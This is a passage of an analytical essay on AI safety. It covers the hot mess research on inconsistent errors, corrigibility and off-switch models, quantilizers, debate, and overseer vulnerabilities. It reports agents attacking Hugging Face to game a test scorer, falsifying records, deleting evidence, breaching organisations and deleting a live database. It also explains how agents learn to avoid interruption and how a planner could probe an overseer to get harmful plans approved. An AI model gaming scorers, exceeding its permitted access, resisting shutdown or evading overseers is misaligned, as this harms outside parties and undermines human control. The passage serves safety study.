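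The results on harmful errors are more encouraging. In customer service, the newest models broke rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, and the language model they used to judge violations could make mistakes. They left these results out of the overall score because an average can hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

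### Better agents and less supervision

Better agents make fewer errors, but people also give them more work, wider access and less supervision. The expected harm is roughly

number of actions × errors per action × share of errors that nobody catches × cost of each error.

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its actions and a human reviewer catches 95% of those errors. One action in 2,000 then does harm. If a new agent makes a tenth as many errors but its user stops reviewing its work, one action in 1,000 does harm. The more reliable agent therefore does twice as much harm over the same number of actions, and more if its user gives it more to do.

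Rabanser and colleagues argue that we should require agents to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, but unacceptable when it works alone. They note that coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability partly because people reviewed the code. Grigorev had removed this check by letting his agent run Terraform commands.

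Users often can't tell when an agent has become reliable enough. An agent with a 0.1% chance of an irreversible error per task has a 61% chance of completing 500 tasks without one, and a user who saw that record would naturally start to trust it. As agents become more capable, I therefore expect the harm from common, minor errors, which users notice and can respond to, to fall more than the harm from rare disasters. Accidents can make users more cautious, at least for a while. Grigorev, for example, now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

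### What a perfect agent can't tell us

An ideal optimizer that wanted to do what Grigorev asked would have deleted only the duplicates. The bound on harm derived from this agent is therefore zero, but the real agent deleted a live database. The bound would be zero whether an agent was 99% or 99.9999% reliable at each step, because both have the same ideal counterpart. It would also be zero for any number of steps, because a perfect agent makes no mistakes.

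An ideal optimizer with a hostile goal is more informative. If Crane had asked what such an agent could do with his token, he might have discovered that it could delete his customers' data. A narrower token would have prevented the blunder as well as an attack, because it limits the harm that any agent can do. But some agents need the power to delete things. The most harm that such an agent could do is the same whether it makes a disastrous mistake once a week or once a century, so someone deciding whether to use it also needs an estimate of how often it errs. (A later section considers whether ordinary safety engineering is enough for this.)

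Assuming a perfect agent can also lead people to overlook the value of a simple precaution, such as a 48-hour delay on deletions. A perfect agent that wanted to help Crane would never need the delay, and a perfect saboteur would try to keep him from noticing the deletion until the 48 hours had passed. The delay is useful mainly with an agent that deletes the wrong volume and doesn't hide the loss.

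## Do today's AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by acting inconsistently?

Running an AI system repeatedly on the same task can help show whether it fails by pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. An agent with a wrong goal should cause similar trouble every time, while an agent that deleted the wrong database because it misread a name might do the job properly on a second run. People who use the perfect optimizer as a prediction expect failures to become more consistent as AI systems become more capable.

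### The hot mess theory

In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many fears about superintelligent AI, he wrote, rest on the assumption that it will be *supercoherent*, meaning that it will pursue a well-defined goal more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals.

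He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also helped write the list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He told the second group to judge coherence by how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided being a "hot mess". Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

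In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, the entities that some people judged smarter were generally the ones that others judged less coherent. This pattern held within each group: living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. The models also looked far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. But the six people who ranked coherence often disagreed, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. He also notes that behaviour may look incoherent because we don't understand it. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but its reasons are harder for us to follow.

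Even if the survey is right, an incoherent agent can be dangerous. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that coherence, as the survey's participants understood it, is unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others. A commenter under his post thinks Google is much more capable but less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. The commenter adds that a young civilization of orcas would be better off living next to nematodes than next to humans, however coherent nematodes are.

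Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3, effective capability still rises from 8 to 30. The survey is therefore some evidence that smart AI won't resemble an ideal optimizer, but it isn't evidence that smart AI will do less harm.

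### How to measure inconsistency

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran AI models about 30 times on each task and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the difference between the model's average output and the right one. *Variance* is the average squared distance between the model's outputs and their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

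error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its outputs are right on average but vary from run to run.

Suppose that three AI systems each control a heater, and that each should keep a room at 20°C:

| System | Average temperature | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22° | 4° | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
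| B | 20.2° | 0.4° | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 80% |
| C | 22° | 0° | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Systems A and B have the same error-incoherence, but A's error is 100 times as large, so you would much rather have B in your house. System C could be an ideal optimizer whose thermometer reads 2° too low. It keeps the reading at exactly 20°, so the room is always 2° too warm. The reading is a proxy objective, and a perfect optimizer of it has an error-incoherence of 0.

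The measure behaves oddly when a task can only succeed or fail. If a program passes a test with probability *q*, the formulas that Hägele and colleagues use for programming tasks give an error of 1 − *q*, a squared bias of (1 − *q*)² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Error-incoherence is then

*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = *q*.

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the model's success rate, so it is 90% for a model that fails one time in ten and 0% for a model that always fails.

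### Longer runs make errors less consistent

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was extreme.

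On every task, the share of these models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

A model can make more mistakes without becoming less consistent. This answers a commenter under RobertM's post who thinks the result is trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on complex tasks. Suppose a model always passes nine out of ten tests and always fails the tenth. On a harder task, it might always pass five and always fail the other five. Its error would rise from 10% to 50%, but its error-incoherence would stay at 0. Error-incoherence would rise only if the model started to pass the same test in some runs and fail it in others.

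Another worry is that difficult questions both take longer and produce less consistent answers, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. This is good evidence that length and inconsistency are correlated even when the question stays the same. It is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a long argument may be able to support several answers when a short one can support only one or two.

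Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting their errors.

Averaging *E* independent answers also helps, because it divides the variance by *E*, though it leaves the bias unchanged. Tests with o4-mini on groups of up to 32 answers fitted this rule. If four copies of system A each estimated the right heater setting and we used the average, the variance would fall from 16 to 4 and the error from 20 to 8. Averaging copies of system C would not reduce the error. Like majority voting, averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

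### Mixed results on model size

Larger models were more accurate, but their errors were not reliably more or less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions and higher on the hardest. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence in Llama 3 models didn't rise with size even on the hardest questions. According to *The Hot Mess of AI*, the length of a model's reasoning predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

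RobertM thinks these results are, on balance, evidence against the hot mess theory. He points out that error-incoherence fell with model size on four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3, and he thinks some of the increases for Qwen3 are noise. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model size and error-incoherence inconsistent. They conclude only that making models larger probably won't eliminate inconsistent errors, especially if people give larger models longer tasks.

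Their clearest evidence that larger models are less consistent comes from an artificial task. They trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer walks downhill on a bowl-shaped function,

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

where *b* is the lowest point and the matrix *A* sets the shape of the bowl. The models saw many examples of the optimizer's steps. Each model then started from new points and took 2,048 steps of its own, and the researchers measured how far from *b* it finished. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster. Variance therefore made up more of the remaining error.

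Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If so, a capable AI would be more like an agent that makes mistakes while pursuing the right goal than one that pursues a wrong goal perfectly.

RobertM replies that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had learned a different objective. At some point they could no longer follow the right path, so they stopped making progress, and this made their errors more consistent. A defender of the paper answers that the experiment is still evidence that models learn the right target first. RobertM has the better argument, because every training example came from an optimizer heading for the right point, so the models had no opportunity to learn a flawed objective from the data.

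### What error-incoherence leaves out

RobertM mainly objects that people will confuse error-incoherence with incoherence in the ordinary sense. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is over 99.9%, but it makes very small errors and could pursue a harmful goal extremely well. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

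Another commenter points out that the best strategy is sometimes random. In the earlier game with one guard and two sites, the best plan is to guard the more valuable site 80% of the time. A perfect player's choices would vary from day to day, and a researcher who compared them with a single right answer would mistake this variation for error.

The measure can also miss deceptive alignment. A model that behaves well only to get through training could have a bias close to zero in tests, and its few remaining errors might vary at random. Its error-incoherence would then be high even though it has a stable, harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein argued that incoherence is less likely to surprise us because developers would see it at every stage. This is true of incoherence itself, but developers can't infer from inconsistent errors that the AI has no hidden plan.

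Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a *dynamical system*, one whose state changes step by step according to some rule. Among all such systems, those that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would almost certainly not optimize one. RobertM quotes a reply he got from Claude Opus 4.5: systems that write grammatical English have measure zero too, yet language models write it because developers train them to. AI companies are also trying hard to build agents that pursue goals over long periods.

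The best defence of the research comes from a commenter who argues that an AI whose competence had outpaced its alignment would usually fail in a consistent way, because it would be good at pursuing the wrong goal. This has happened in a simple platform game, where an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If capable models mostly make inconsistent errors, that is some evidence that they are not like this agent. But the same commenter thinks a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. That seems right, since an AI can have a wrong goal that the tests never reveal.

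### A flawed objective makes errors more consistent

Most of the researchers' tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that none involved a seriously flawed objective. This matters because they divide bias itself into two parts:

bias = bias from the model + bias from the objective

Bias can come from the model, when its average behaviour differs from what its training objective specifies, or from the objective, when it differs from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a flawed objective will come to dominate the error, because greater capability reduces the other parts of the error but not this one.

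Suppose system A's 2° bias comes entirely from having the same faulty thermometer as system C. As A becomes more skilful, its standard deviation falls from 4° to 1° and its error-incoherence falls from 80% to 20%. Once the variation is gone completely, A behaves exactly like C, and its error has fallen from 20 to 4. More skill can't reduce the remaining error because the thermometer is still wrong.

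The hot mess theory and the fear of a perfect optimizer are therefore compatible. An AI may become less consistent on longer tasks and still get better at optimizing a flawed proxy on tasks of a given length. Hägele and colleagues recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimizer with goals nobody trained it to have.

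### What the researchers revised

The researchers accepted some of RobertM's criticisms in a reply written on their behalf. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract says instead that their failures become more incoherent, and it renames the measure "error-incoherence". The researchers' blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents.

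The revised abstract still predicts that future AIs will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. This prediction goes well beyond the experiments, which show that 2025 models' errors were less consistent when the models worked for longer. The experiments don't show how often a more capable AI would have a wrong goal or how much harm it would do if it had one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

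In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for roughly 30–40% of the programs.

Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". An independent investigation in August, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found a different motive. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days working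 at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

By then the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task. They had worked it out within hours of starting to share messages. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how they got the flag and reject it if they had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

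They were mistaken about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent got the flag, so any agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents acted consistently in this case. They divided the work among themselves and kept working towards the same end for days, and one whose budget was running out passed its notes to another with the same task. They also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside the limits of the test, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions.

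The agents weren't ideal optimizers of their own scores either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would help the other agents cheat. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. Cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. A few agents also tried to delete records even though they had correctly concluded that this would not remove the real evidence.

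The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, although this model had taken part in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. They could not question the internal OpenAI model that ran the rest. They inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not give the real causes of their behaviour.

In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; most of their deception was aimed at the automated scorer. Even so, agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the records the investigators examined. These were obvious, small-scale tests, but a more careful version could have misled human readers too.

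### A coherent attack that was also a blunder

The attack shows how much error-incoherence depends on which runs we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose it launched 20,000, and we count an agent as failing if it joined the attack. Then 96.5% succeeded, so the error-incoherence is 96.5% and the attack looks like almost pure inconsistency. But of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages while the attack was growing, over 90% joined, so the error-incoherence among them is under 10%. Neither number is a proper measurement, because the agents influenced one another, but they illustrate that a harmful behaviour can be rare across all runs and still be highly organized when it happens.

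The attack was also a blunder, because the agents would have had no reason for it if they had known how OpenAI scored them. An ideal optimizer with a high score as its only goal and an accurate model of the scorer would have submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone. That would still have been cheating, but it would not have harmed an outside company. The real agents did more harm because they combined a bad goal with a false belief about the scoring.

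An ideal optimizer with the same false belief might be worse than the real agents, since it could have attacked Hugging Face more effectively. The comparison therefore depends on whether a perfect optimizer has perfect information or only makes the best use of the information it has. In the omnipotence test the agent knows every fact, so it would not hold the false belief, and a designer who imagined only such an agent trying to maximize its score could have overlooked this attack.

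### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An agent ordered to attack practice computers might mistake a real company's computers for part of the exercise. In that case, it has a false belief about its target and may have no wrong goal. If it realizes that the computers are real and continues, it is putting the task ahead of limits that its developers would obviously want it to respect.

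Either explanation could account for the breaches. One way to tell them apart would be to repeat such a test in a sealed simulation and give the agent clear evidence that the target is outside the exercise. An agent that had only mistaken its target should stop. If someone had told OpenAI's agents the truth about the scorer, most of them would probably have left Hugging Face alone too, but they would still have submitted the flags obtained by cheating.

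## Which safety measures depend on how close the agent is to ideal?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they were wrong about how OpenAI scored them. A safety measure that relies on an agent having accurate beliefs could fail with agents like these. Other measures rely on an agent being too weak to get around them, and fail when the agent becomes stronger.

### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), MIRI's Scott Garrabrant asks whether a plan for safe AI would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI's abilities changed.

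A plan is robust to *scaling up* if it doesn't depend on the AI being weak. One plan that isn't robust is to restrict an AI so that the best way to earn its reward has a side effect the designers want. A stronger AI may find a way around the restrictions and earn the reward without the side effect. Garrabrant suggests checking for this problem by imagining that the AI actually maximizes whatever it is optimizing, which is similar to Yudkowsky's omnipotence test.

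A plan is robust to *scaling down* if it doesn't depend on the AI being strong. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what people would say and does only what the predicted people approve of. The plan works if the predictions are perfect, but a weaker AI will get some of them wrong, and the errors may multiply if the plan stacks many predicted people. If each predicted person consults two more and the stack is ten levels deep, the AI makes 1,023 predictions. If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Garrabrant warns that such a system could pursue a goal that looks random.

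A safety measure is robust to *relative scale* if it doesn't depend on the parts of the AI being similarly powerful. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Adam Shimi restates scaling up as "does it break in the limit of optimality?" and scaling down as "does it only work in the limit of optimality?" Imagining a perfect optimizer is a good way to answer the first question. But a plan that works only in the limit will pass that test and then fail with a real AI. Shimi also doubts that relative scale is as fundamental, since developers often train both parts the same way and can expect them to have similar abilities.

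Garrabrant concedes that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that we may have to rely on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far.

### A robot that may ignore its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which picks the action's value at the start and reveals it only to the human.

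Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. The human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring: 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

The robot therefore defers as long as *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 0.5, it defers when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong about the action than the robot is.

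Now suppose the robot wrongly believes that the chance of +10 is 0.99. It expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10*e* from deferring, so it defers only if *e* is below 0.01. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot acts without deferring, which is really worth 2, while deferring would have been worth 5.5. If the 0.99 were correct, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring only 9.4. Whether the robot's refusal to defer helps the human therefore depends on whether its confidence is justified.

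Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the human always decides correctly. But a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. Refusing to defer can be sensible. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot that knows too little is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also warn that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, investigate, and decide for itself. A more capable robot will probably have more such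 sources, so it may have less reason to defer.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot's model of human values may contain a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A number *θ* that describes the human's preferences is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ*, which is either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot uses 2 + 52*θ* for the risky action, which is either 2 or 54.

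The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever *θ* is, so nothing the human tells it about *θ* will change its decision. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and *θ* is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her overall average by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in any other case, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it.

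The human does better if designers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. She can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown, which gets her 1 if the AI works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works, the faulty version does so and her average is negative again. Carey also considers rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a working AI shut down, so the human gains nothing. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the AI's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that total.

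Carey's faulty AI reasons perfectly from a false premise. Earlier theorems showed that a perfect reasoner does no harm on average when it overrides people, provided its beliefs are correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate about whether these agents' not always obeying is "a feature" or "a bug". Disobedience helps when the AI's beliefs are better than ours, but people want an off switch mainly for when they aren't. Carey therefore recommends relying on one small module that designers can verify, because it is much harder to make all the AI's beliefs about human values correct.

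Designers who test only a weak agent might never notice a problem that arises when a stronger one discovers how to rewire its own reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which an agent can switch itself off and earn zero reward from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything else it could earn. It proves that no single reward can make a perfect maximizer meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in all such environments. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards.

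### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent can also learn by trial and error to avoid being shut down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

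Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it learns to do so depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action in each situation, and after each step they adjust the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

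Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An interruption changes the agent's next action, so it directly affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's, which uses the best next action whether or not somebody stops the agent from taking it.

In one example, an agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying put or 1 a step by taking a route on which a human can interrupt it. With *γ* = 0.5, staying put is worth 1.8 in total, while the route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if the human interrupts at least half the time. Q-learning still learns to prefer the route, but Sarsa learns to stay put, where nobody can interrupt it. With Orseau and Armstrong's small fix, Sarsa calculates its target during an interruption from an action the agent would have chosen for itself.

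Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether an ideal agent could be safely interruptible. They rejected AIXI because it may never explore enough to learn the best behaviour. Instead, they used an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which no computer could run. This agent learns to act optimally, on average over time, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They proved that, with minor modifications, it is safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense, in which any bias from the interruptions averages out over time.

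Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents" gives a good counterexample to the idea that every ideal agent must resist shutdown, but it works because the agent ignores future interruptions. The paper also shows that an agent which takes future interruptions into account and plans optimally may avoid them, so in this case a more accurate view of the future makes an agent less safe.

The guarantee also requires the button to fail sometimes, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place can't explore enough. For the ideal agent, the chance that an interruption takes effect at step *t* is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, the button fails about 14% of the time at step 1,000 and 7% at step 1,000,000.

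The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so the agent can't do irreversible damage. The proof also assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely often, so it doesn't cover an agent that is still learning. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, and they leave open whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers usually use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so we can't assume that the Q-learning results apply to those models.

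### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit how hard an agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a design by Jessica Taylor called a *quantilizer*. Her example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A perfect optimizer will cause one if that is the most profitable plan.

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of plans, such as the plans that human traders would write. It ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1%, it picks from the best 1% of human plans. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

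average cost of the quantilizer's plans ≤ average cost of the base plans / *q*.

Cost here means harm that the agent's goal leaves out. Suppose 1 human plan in 10,000 causes a crash that costs $1 million, and the others do no such harm:

| *q* | Highest possible chance of a crash | Bound on average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies people) | 0.01% | $100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | $10,000 |
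| 0.01% | 100% | $1,000,000 |

This bound doesn't depend on how well the agent ranks plans by profit, which is unusual among the measures in this section. A very capable quantilizer might put every plan that causes a crash at the top, and the table already allows for this. One that ranked plans at random would copy people.

Quantilizing needs a base distribution that we trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If the agent learns the distribution by imitating people, and the learned distribution makes plans that cause crashes ten times as likely as they are among people, the bound on the risk of a crash is ten times too low.

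The bound also requires counting harms separately from benefits. Suppose half of all human plans do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average hidden effect is 0, but a quantilizer with *q* = 50% might pick only from the harmful half.

Finally, the quantilizer has to choose whole plans. If it chooses ten steps separately with *q* = 10%, it can be up to 10 billion times as likely as a person to take a particular sequence of steps. Each step would look fairly ordinary, but the plan as a whole might be one that no person would follow.

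The main objection to quantilizers is that they give up too much performance. If 1 human plan in a million is brilliant, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% will pick it at most once in 10,000 attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects such limits as sacrificing too much performance for the safety they add, because they restrict an agent's good planning as well as its bad. It also discusses more selective limits, such as not rewarding an agent in training for effects beyond a short time horizon. This removes an incentive for elaborate schemes without reducing performance on short tasks.

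### Debates that need a perfect debater

In *AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue about an answer that is too complicated for a human to check. One might write a large program while the other looks for bugs. They narrow their disagreement to one small claim, such as which version of a library the program uses, and the human judges only that claim.

The original proof that honesty wins assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain why this assumption matters in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A fast test can show both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't find the factors. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that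 no range contains an actual factor. To win, the honest debater must pick a range that does. A debater with unlimited computing power could find the factors and win, but no known method lets a real debater find them in a reasonable time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the honest debater has a one in ten chance of picking it. If the liar does this for six rounds, the chance falls to one in a million. The original form of debate is therefore not robust to scaling down, even when both debaters have the same ability.

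*Prover-estimator debate* changes what the honest side has to do. The prover breaks an argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward grows with the size of the error. If neither side can find the false subclaim among ten, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 point.

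Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that can win on average with comparable computing power. This is an improvement because the honest side no longer has to solve problems that its opponent can't. But the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. It includes a factor of 2^(3*k*) for *k* subclaims, which is 64 when *k* is 2 and about a billion when *k* is 10.

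An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρε*, for some small number *ρ*. Suppose two-thirds of studies say a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100. The number of debates needed to give a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, this factor is 64 for the drug and a million for the proof.

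The estimator can defeat a true argument that is unstable, so the method errs on the side of rejecting arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs with software and reserving debate for less exact claims.

Their guarantee applies on average, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. It also assumes that training finds good strategies for both sides. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the latest version corrects.

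### Overseers with hidden weaknesses

Debate and many other safety measures use one AI to check another. The checker may have weaknesses that ordinary tests don't reveal.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs. The AI won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, and the weakness remained even after researchers trained KataGo against the attack.

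*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, adds that the attacker needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go should have been a hard case for the attacker. It is a zero-sum game, so Go programs are built to resist opponents. KataGo also searches ahead, using a method that would find the best move if it ran for long enough. Longer searches made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined 10 million positions for each move.

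This makes relative scale more complicated than it is in Garrabrant's example. Giving a planner and its checker similar abilities may not be enough, though Shimi is right that developers can often do so. A planner that is worse than its checker at almost everything could still get a harmful plan approved with one trick. Suppose an overseer approves 1 harmful plan in 10,000. A planner that proposes a single harmful plan at random will almost certainly fail, but if it can first privately test 50,000 random harmful plans on a copy of the overseer, it has a 99% chance of finding one that passes.

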